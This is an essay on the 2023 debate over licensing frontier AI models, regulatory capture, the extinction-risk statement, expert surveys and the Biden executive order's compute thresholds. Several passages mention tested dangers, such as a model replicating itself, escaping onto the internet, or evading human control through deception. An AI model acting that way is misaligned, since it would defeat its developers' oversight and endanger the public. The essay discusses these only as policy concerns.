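# The 2023 debate over regulatory capture, AI licensing and open-source models

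## Altman's licensing proposal and the first charge of regulatory capture

In 2023 politicians, AI companies and their critics argued over whether governments should license the most capable AI models, and over who would profit if they did. The argument became prominent on 16 May, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that could grant and revoke such licences. Altman cited safety, saying that future models might help someone create a new biological agent, or copy themselves out of their developers' control. Critics called this regulatory capture, arguing that only a few rich companies, including OpenAI, could afford to comply, and that the rules would fall hardest on developers who give their models away.

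People on both sides often treated three questions as one: whether the danger was real, whether the executives who warned of it were sincere, and whether the rules would have shielded their companies from competition. The answers can differ, since an executive who sincerely fears a real danger can still propose a rule that ruins a smaller competitor, and a good rule can come from a cynical executive.

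Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence makes public policy serve private interests against the public interest. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries buy with votes and money. He counted control over the entry of new rivals among the main things an industry seeks. On this model, an established company may welcome a strict rule if the rule hurts newcomers more. This is less obvious than the weak regulator many people picture, who lets companies do as they please. Consumers pay higher prices, but each of them loses too little to organise against the rule. In 2023, most people who spoke of capture meant only this use of strict rules against newcomers.

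Licensing here means that no one may develop or release a model without the government's prior permission, which the government can withdraw. Requiring developers to register a model or report its test results is less restrictive, because they don't have to wait for approval. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. In 2023, speakers usually called such models "open source". OpenAI shared the weights of GPT-4, its best model at the time, only with its partner Microsoft, and customers used the model over the internet.

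### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The subcommittee heard three witnesses: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known sceptic about current AI. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the session.

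Altman described the plan most plainly to Senator John Kennedy, who had asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Safety standards would require a model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release; one example was whether the model could replicate itself and escape onto the internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

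Altman's written proposal was looser than his spoken one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for "licensing or registration requirements", which allowed for a scheme without prior permission. The registration option got little attention at the hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models with nuclear power plants and asked whether they too should need a licence. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for this, but he had given up that position by 2025.

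Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do in 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff pressed for a definition that a statute could use, and Altman offered two. The easier one was a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies, which would have to change as algorithms improved. Altman preferred a capability threshold, a test of what the model can do, though it would be harder to write. As examples, he named the ability to influence a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The persuasion test would have been hard to keep narrow. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited an unpublished study in which opinionated language models shifted their users' views. Altman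 said that startups, individual researchers and the open-source community working below the threshold should be able to continue under a different framework.

Marcus, who applied the word "capture" to AI licensing late in the hearing, supported regulation. He wanted a cabinet-level AI agency and a safety review before wide release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the US. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman answered first. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that one danger was a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus then named regulatory capture and described rules that do little for safety and "keep out the little players". He added that he fully agreed with Altman.

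The exemption for small developers was therefore part of the proposal from the first day, not a concession to critics. This is some evidence that Altman was sincere, as is the remark by Marcus, who was sitting next to him, that Altman's fear was plain to see. Neither shows what effect the rules would have. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most capable models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, since the public would have fewer developers to watch. This safety argument favoured an outcome that also suited OpenAI's market position.

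Montgomery wanted strict rules on risky uses of AI, such as in elections, but none on the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency for AI, she said "I don't think so". She allowed that some tools might need a licence, however, and later told Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) raised a similar worry from outside the industry, that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the agencies that already have powers over AI. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman's call, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* noted. Because large companies were giving Congress different advice, it is hard to claim that "the industry" wanted licences. Senator Josh Hawley distrusted agencies altogether, arguing that the companies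 they oversee usually end up controlling them, and proposed letting injured people sue instead.

### What a licence might require

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, set out what such a regime could contain. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers, all writing without their employers' endorsement. They focused on frontier models, which they defined as general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and particularly on those that might severely harm public safety. They thought that regulating uses, as IBM preferred, was not enough, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, users can get around a released model's safeguards, and a model can spread through publication or theft to people no regulator can reach.

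Licences were the strictest of several ways they considered to enforce safety standards. Much like drug approval, a deployment licence would require the developer to show that the finished model meets the standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would be required before training. The case for it is that thieves can steal an unreleased model, and that companies use new models internally and try them on small groups well before launch. Its conditions might include protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before a new training run.

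The authors thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they said it could be an excessive burden on the models of 2023. They listed centralisation of power and regulatory capture among the dangers of their proposal. Much of what they wrote on capture concerned a regulator who depends on the companies for expertise and comes to favour them. They suggested safeguards such as a waiting period before officials may work for companies they have regulated. For smaller developers, they suggested subsidies and said the rules might exempt any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold that later appeared in the Biden executive order that autumn. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone.

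### How strict rules could help the companies that ask for them

The critics argued that licensing favours large developers because the costs of compliance do not shrink with the size of the applicant. Any developer who wants a licence needs lawyers, security staff, tests and outside audits, and must then wait while officials decide. A large developer can spread these costs over a large budget and many customers. A small one may give up, never start, or build its product on a large developer's model. The large developer then has fewer rivals and can charge more, so it is better off with the rule if the extra profit exceeds its own compliance costs. The agency also needs people who understand frontier models and finds most of them in the companies that already hold licences, so those companies' habits tend to become the standard for the next applicant.

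Suppose, using invented figures, that compliance costs $5 million per model, whatever the model's size. That is 5 per cent of a $100 million training budget but 100 per cent of a $5 million one, so the smaller developer would have to double its budget or train nothing. If the cost were instead proportional to the budget, the smaller developer would pay $250,000 and neither would gain an advantage. The effect on competition therefore depends on how much of the cost is fixed, which nobody could measure in 2023 because there was no licensing scheme.

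If developers that spend less than $100 million on computation are exempt, the small developer in this example pays nothing and the large one pays its 5 per cent. The rule then burdens only the incumbent, which is the opposite of what the objection claims. But the exemption does not cover a newcomer that can raise $100 million and wants to overtake OpenAI. For that company, getting permission matters more than the $5 million, since a delay or refusal could end its chance of catching up.

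### The threshold and the falling cost of training

Much of the case against the threshold was in print before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. In June, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, governments would have to monitor ever smaller customers, in every country. Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that a compute threshold might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most.

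Their evidence was suggestive. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given performance fell 44-fold. Falcon, one of the best open-weight language models of the day, had needed 384 graphics processors for 60 days, which they priced at under $1 million. The hourly rates they quoted give a range of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though bulk buyers pay less. Falcon showed that a capable model was cheap to train in 2023. The proposed exemption would have spared even a model this capable, because a run of that length, at the processors' theoretical top speed, comes to less than one hundredth of the 10^26-operation threshold.

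The trend is the better argument. If language models followed the image classifiers' curve, which is a large assumption, performance that cost $100 million at the start would cost $5 million after about five and a half years. Under a fixed capability threshold, the small developer in the example would then cross the threshold and owe the full $5 million. Under a fixed compute threshold, the effect depends on why costs fall. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^26 operations and so bring them over the threshold. Better algorithms yield the same capability with fewer operations, so small developers stay exempt while building the models the threshold was meant to cover.

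Anderljung and colleagues recognised that second effect and suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula. This would restore the licence's safety purpose, but it would also bring smaller developers under the licence. They also considered raising the threshold to match the most capable models that testing had shown to be harmless, which would exempt small developers as long as the tests kept finding no danger. But if a particular ability is dangerous, such as giving real help with a pathogen, it is still dangerous in a $5 million model, and exempting the developer would leave that danger unregulated.

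A high licensing threshold also has critics on the safety side. Brookings called licensing "especially insufficient" if it covers only efforts above a certain scale. Carpenter and Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying FDA-style approval would suit frontier models badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define.

Kapoor and Narayanan also claimed that licensing would concentrate the market and so worsen several risks. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, someone rejected by one may be rejected by all of them. This argument is a little at odds with the claim that nobody could enforce a licence. The two can both be true if startups and universities obey the law and stop their work while criminals ignore it. With the threshold at $100 million, though,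 few startups or universities would have been doing work that needed a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture". By the definition used here, it was at most an attempt at capture, since no licensing law had resulted from it.

### Conditions that an open-weight developer cannot meet

A licence could also impose conditions that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot meet, whatever its budget. It might require the developer to monitor how people use the model, cut off anyone who misuses it, and withdraw it if a new danger comes to light. OpenAI can do this with GPT-4 because every request goes through servers that it or Microsoft controls. Once weights are published, other people hold copies on their own machines and can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Even restricted sharing can fail. In February 2023 Meta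 gave approved researchers the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

For models with dangerous capabilities, Anderljung and colleagues recommended conditions of this kind, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning (further training on new data). They also wanted developers to be able to roll a model back at short notice, which might mean withholding its weights until release looked safe. They called open-sourcing an important public good and wanted restrictions only where a frontier model might be dangerous.

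The exemption offers less protection here than it does on cost, because anyone can take an open-weight model trained with less computation than the threshold and train it further until the total exceeds it. The paper therefore floated minimal requirements on the release of open models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less computation than the threshold. By its own price estimate, these requirements would apply to training runs costing as little as $1 million to $10 million, but would narrowly exclude Falcon.

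Such a rule favours companies that keep their weights private. It also follows from the safety argument alone, because someone worried about biological weapons would want to prevent the release of a model that nobody can recall. The rule by itself is therefore poor evidence of motive. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a March 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that it would be unwise to open-source very powerful AI, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, not what the law should be.

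### Howard and Gurley

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, began *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can build one that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, while people inside the companies and anyone who steals the weights have full access. If AI becomes very powerful, that difference in access becomes a difference in power, perhaps one that no state can check, and the board that decides who may build models becomes worth capturing. Howard wanted the law to govern uses of AI, through liability for harm, disclosure, and safety checks wherever someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

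Howard worried much less about profit than about concentrated power. If AI progress stalls, he wrote, licensing might bring "some regulatory capture of a fairly valuable product space", which society could live with. Limiting licensing to models above a threshold does not address his main fear, because those are the models whose power worries him. A better reply is that power may concentrate even without licensing. Altman expected that few companies could afford to train frontier models either way, and an agency with access to those models could at least see what the companies had built. Howard preferred to release frontier models openly, so that all of society could study the threats and defend against them. That is safer only if defenders gain more from free access than attackers do, which neither side could demonstrate in 2023. His claim that developing a model cannot in itself do harm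 is weaker, because a thief could take the model before release and would be unlikely to follow rules on its use.

By September the charge had become a slogan. Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, got a conference audience in Los Angeles to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" and quoted Stigler's dictum that regulation "is designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit". Mollman reported that Gurley drew part of his evidence from Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment whose technology appealed to mayors who hoped to offer free wireless internet downtown. Gurley said that Verizon and Comcast had their lobbyists push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect their position, and that similar rules spread to other states. He believed the leading AI companies were disparaging open source because they knew it was "their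 biggest threat".

The Tropos story shows that incumbents will use a legislature against a cheap rival, but not that a licence with a $100 million floor would have the same effect. Most startups would fall far below that floor, so their exposure is indirect. A startup that builds on an open-weight model depends on someone else to train it, and if the best open-weight models cannot qualify for a licence, the startup has to buy from OpenAI or Google, even if it is exempt itself. Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, objected instead to the talk's closing praise of Silicon Valley's distance from Washington, which he thought was poor guidance for startups entering a regulated market. Mollman pointed out that venture capitalists stand to gain when the startups they fund can challenge the leaders. Altman had told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI.

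## The extinction statement and the claim that companies inflated the fear

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention licences, thresholds or open models. The Center, a non-profit, wanted to make it easier for experts to talk about the most severe risks and to show them how many others shared their concern.

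The signers who ran AI companies included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The best-known academics were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT. Other signers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but Meta's leaders had not.

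Altman had 375 co-signers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). The Center sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". These categories don't separate company staff from academics, since Hassabis and Amodei both count as scientists. Of the first fifty signers on the Center's page, 22 are at universities or research institutes, 21 are at technology companies (counting David Silver, who gives both DeepMind and University College London) and 7 are elsewhere, such as the US congressman Ted Lieu. The page lists well-known people first, so the proportions may be different further down.

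### The accusations

Some critics questioned whether the signers' actions matched their warning. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day by Howard's group fast.ai, argued that if the signers thought the danger was close, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. It concluded that most signers probably thought runaway AI was some way off, and that more urgent harms deserved more attention.

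A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) accused the companies of profiteering in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which economists use for the odd coalition behind American bans on alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed the legal shops that competed with them. In Andreessen's version the Baptists believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out startups and open source. He called the Baptists' position so extreme that he would "do something I would normally not do and question their motives as well". Andreessen also had a financial stake in AI. TIME reported that his fund had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

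Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, said in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* on 30 October that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Business Insider quoted him as calling that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". He thought the idea that AI could cause extinction and the idea of licensing it were both bad, and that together they made a "massively, colossally dumb" policy.

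Ng told the newspaper that he favoured "thoughtful regulation". Two weeks later, in a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he argued that governments should regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses a language model, rather than the model itself. He approved of the way the European Union's AI Act treated software that sorts job applications. But besides licensing, he also opposed the Act's reporting requirements for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on).

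On 29 October, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued with the physicist Max Tegmark on X. He wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture, and that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted open AI research banned. DailyAI reproduces the posts. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, so such a ban would have hurt it more than almost anyone. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* speculated that Meta hoped to make Llama a common standard, as Google had done with Android, and to earn money from services built on it. The article also pointed out that LeCun could have worked wherever he liked, and so probably meant what he said.

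These critics made different claims. Ng's statement in his interview, taken literally, was that companies invented the fear. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the argument started inside the companies, or with people they paid, and spread from there. Another possible charge is that executives play up a fear they do not share. Private messages that contradict the public warnings would support this charge, as would warnings that began only once a company had something to protect. The mildest charge is that companies benefit from a fear that other people hold sincerely. A critic would only have to show that the fear helped bring about rules or sales that favour those companies.

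Ng moved between these claims. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter published in The Batch the same week as the interview, he wrote that he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. LeCun had seen the word "lying" in coverage of Ng's interview and declined to use it. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he wrote that he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but were wrong, exaggerated the danger, and had a superiority complex that made them trust only themselves with AI.

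### The argument is older than the companies

The claim that companies invented the fear is wrong, because scientists were already voicing it in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1951 Alan Turing told a Manchester audience that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that people who build a machine that acts too fast to interrupt had better be certain that its goal is what they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described what became known as an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than they could, so its successors would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it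 was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*, and Russell, at Berkeley, was giving similar warnings by the same year. The worry extended beyond a few authors. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a survey whose first results came out in 2014, found that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from machine intelligence at human level and beyond at about one in three.

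If anything, the argument that AI could cause human extinction helped shape these companies, since several of their founders had absorbed it before they had anything to sell. The companies may still have amplified the fear. The statement would have drawn less attention in 2023 without ChatGPT, or without the signatures of the people who ran the leading laboratories.

### Whether the executives believed it

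Hinton replied to Ng on 31 October that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, and he called this a "datapoint" that did not fit the conspiracy theory. It is good evidence of Hinton's sincerity, since he gave up a post at a leading AI company and gained no obvious commercial advantage from the warning. It is little evidence of the sincerity of Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who kept their jobs. LeCun did not dispute that Hinton was sincere. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes his reply that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models.

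Hassabis told CNBC that DeepMind was not trying to achieve regulatory capture. The denial alone is weak evidence, since an executive who was seeking capture would probably deny it too, but he also gave reasons, which NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports. He sorted the risks into present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control. He argued that governments should start on the last of these early, not on the eve of something dangerous. He said misuse was a question of "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems", which bears directly on LeCun's fear that access to open models would be limited.

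Earlier statements are better evidence, because the speakers had less to protect when they made them. In a 2011 interview Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century, when the company was a small startup with no product. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These statements rule out the theory that either man adopted the fear in 2023 to fend off open-source rivals. The fear could still have had other uses, since even a founder with no product has an incentive to attract investors. Ng pointed out in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, that a frightening technology can attract them, because anything powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot.

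The chief executives of the largest technology companies mostly avoided the subject of existential risk from AI or dismissed it. Huddleston (2017) reported in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'* that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had spent the summer of 2017 arguing with Elon Musk, who did warn of catastrophe, while Google's head of AI, John Giannandrea, complained of "unwarranted hype". In 2023 neither Sundar Pichai of Google nor Satya Nadella of Microsoft signed the extinction statement, though some of their senior staff did. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the model developer Cohere, called existential risk an unproductive subject for public policy. Mostaque signed even though his company was known for releasing the weights of its image generator for free and so had much to lose from limits on open models.

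This doesn't look like a common Big Tech strategy, but it doesn't rule out that the laboratories inflated the fear. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to sell except frontier models, so they stood to gain most from rules that kept other developers out. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, and Google owned DeepMind, so both could benefit from such rules even if their chief executives said nothing about extinction.

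None of the accusers produced a private message in which an executive admitted to not believing the warnings. The closest thing to one was a public remark in March by Sutskever, who said competition was a more salient reason than safety for keeping OpenAI's models closed. That remark shows mixed motives for a business decision, and Sutskever signed the extinction statement two months later.

The fast.ai test does not settle the matter either. Someone can think AI may kill everyone and still build it because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Hinton, who came to regret his own part in the field, called a version of this "the normal excuse". The belief is convenient, but people can hold convenient beliefs sincerely. The evidence suggests that the executives' fear was real, though there is no way to tell how far they overstated it.

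### Why the charge of profiting survives

Hinton's resignation and the long history of the argument suggest that the fear is sincere, but they don't rebut the claim that companies benefit from it. Bootleggers benefit more when the Baptists are sincere, because legislators are more likely to listen to sincere Baptists. LeCun could therefore call Hinton's help inadvertent without contradicting himself. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made the charge more harshly, calling the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote products and shore up its position.

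Bengio accepted part of this worry. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he urged governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies, and ranked the concentration of power second only to existential risk. But he thought the critics had misjudged the financial incentives. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that technology lobbies had watered down or deflected attempts at legislation in many countries, and that opponents of regulation often had a financial interest in going faster. Bengio and the critics could both be right, since a company may want strict rules for its rivals and loose ones for itself.

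The charge also depends on the fear having persuaded people, and Ng supplied some evidence that it often had not. He wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that when he raised extinction with senior US officials in late 2023, the subject tended to produce "eye-rolls". The officials worried about disinformation, he wrote, and one faction wanted to slow open source down because adversaries might use it. In a 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he cited a British study in which warnings of extinction had largely failed to turn the public against AI. If he is right, a company that wanted Washington to shut out open models would have done better to warn about China than about extinction.

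Fear can also help a company without any new law, by making its product look powerful. LeCun made this argument in May 2026, after leaving Meta and founding AMI Labs. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) quotes him as saying that chief executives have a "vested interest" in talking up the power of what they sell. He was attacking Amodei's forecasts of job losses, but the same reasoning applies to warnings of extinction.

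### What researchers outside the boardrooms thought

The accusation that companies inflated the fear of extinction would have been much stronger if only executives had held that fear, but many AI researchers also saw a risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Some work for AI companies, but few run one. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the 1,321 who got this question, half answered 5 per cent or more, and the mean was 16.2 per cent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. The mean was higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Even so,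 68.3 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

The median of 5 per cent should be treated with caution, because only about 15 per cent of the invited researchers took part, and those with strong views may have been keener to reply. The survey also came after months of publicity about extinction, though a smaller round in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, had produced the same median. Grace and colleagues warned that experts in AI research are not experts in forecasting, and their own results support this. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the researchers were asked about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, the date moved to 2116.

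Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage also had a median of 5 per cent. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" instead, the median was about 750,000 times lower. The 5 per cent figure from AI researchers therefore shows that many of them took the danger seriously, but it does not measure how likely extinction is.

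Newer surveys have not replaced AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The group ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research worried least. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps worried people read about them. Selection can matter a great deal. At a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5 per cent before the talks began.

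### What a motive can and cannot show

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments and have to rely on experts, so the experts' motives matter. To take invented figures, suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, and an executive who gains from the warning would give it with 90 per cent probability if the danger were real and 80 per cent if it were not. Hearing the executive's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 5.6 per cent. Suppose instead that the warning comes from a disinterested scientist, who would give it with 90 per cent probability if the danger were real and 30 per cent if it were not. The listener's estimate should then rise to about 14 per cent.

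The executive's motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not show that the danger is false, so it gives the listener no reason to lower their belief below 5 per cent. The same discount applies to reassurance from LeCun while he worked for Meta, from Andreessen, and from Ng, whose AI Fund invests in startups. Ng came close to this view in 2024, when he wrote that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

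The two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Ng had asked people worried about extinction how it would happen and found their answers vague. He wrote that he could not prove AI would never wipe out humanity, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth would never lead hostile aliens here. Bengio replied to this kind of argument that nobody knows how to ensure that a smarter-than-human AI behaves as its developers intend, and that with stakes this high, people who say there is nothing to worry about need strong evidence. He also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is, on the grounds that the 5 per cent probability from the researcher survey is not tiny. He trusted the survey about as much as economists' long-range forecasts, enough to take it seriously but not enough to decide policy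 on it alone.

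## The Biden executive order, the Bletchley summit and open models

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day Ng's interview appeared and the day after LeCun's posts about lobbying. The two sides, which had been arguing about proposals, now had a legal text. It was much milder than the licensing scheme Altman had described in May.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition, based mostly on capability, covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.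 A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote testing guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other dangers. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

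Because capability is hard to judge in advance, the order also set a compute threshold, as Altman had suggested to Ossoff. Until Commerce defined something better, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July and priced at roughly $100 million. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. At the same price per operation, a run of that size would cost around $100,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so the biological threshold was the part of the order most likely to affect small developers.

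The order required companies to report, but not to obtain a license. A company could report that its model gave useful advice about pathogens and publish the weights the next day, and section 4 gave no official the power to stop it. The order therefore avoided the two features of licensing that worried critics most: nobody had to wait for approval, and an open-weight developer could comply in full. When asked about protecting its weights, the developer could truthfully answer that it planned to publish them.

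Critics could still see the reports as a first step toward regulation. The order asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, publication or use of models that might help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on models with widely available weights and to send the president recommendations, possibly including regulation.

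### Which models crossed the threshold

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. It trained the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about 1/120 of the threshold. A year later Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation used to train published models.

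| Model | Weights at launch | Estimated training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | open | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | closed | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

Even GPT-4 was well below the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in February 2025. When Biden signed the order, the general threshold therefore covered no model known to have been released, open or closed. Critics accused the companies closest to the threshold of wanting it.

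It is uncertain whether an open-weight model has crossed the threshold since. Epoch's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has none. Grok 3 would be the first if xAI published its weights, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that Musk promised in February 2026 to do so. The other candidates are the large Chinese models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them per token, and only those count in the formula. To reach 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning adds to the total number of operations, but K3 probably falls short.

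K3 also illustrates an objection from Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Delangue compared compute thresholds to regulating software by counting lines of code. A short program can be more dangerous than a long one, and much the same is true of training runs. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, describes K3 as the first open model to beat every closed one on a blind coding leaderboard, and its training as about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If K3 did stay under 10^26, the order's threshold would not have covered a model at or near the frontier.

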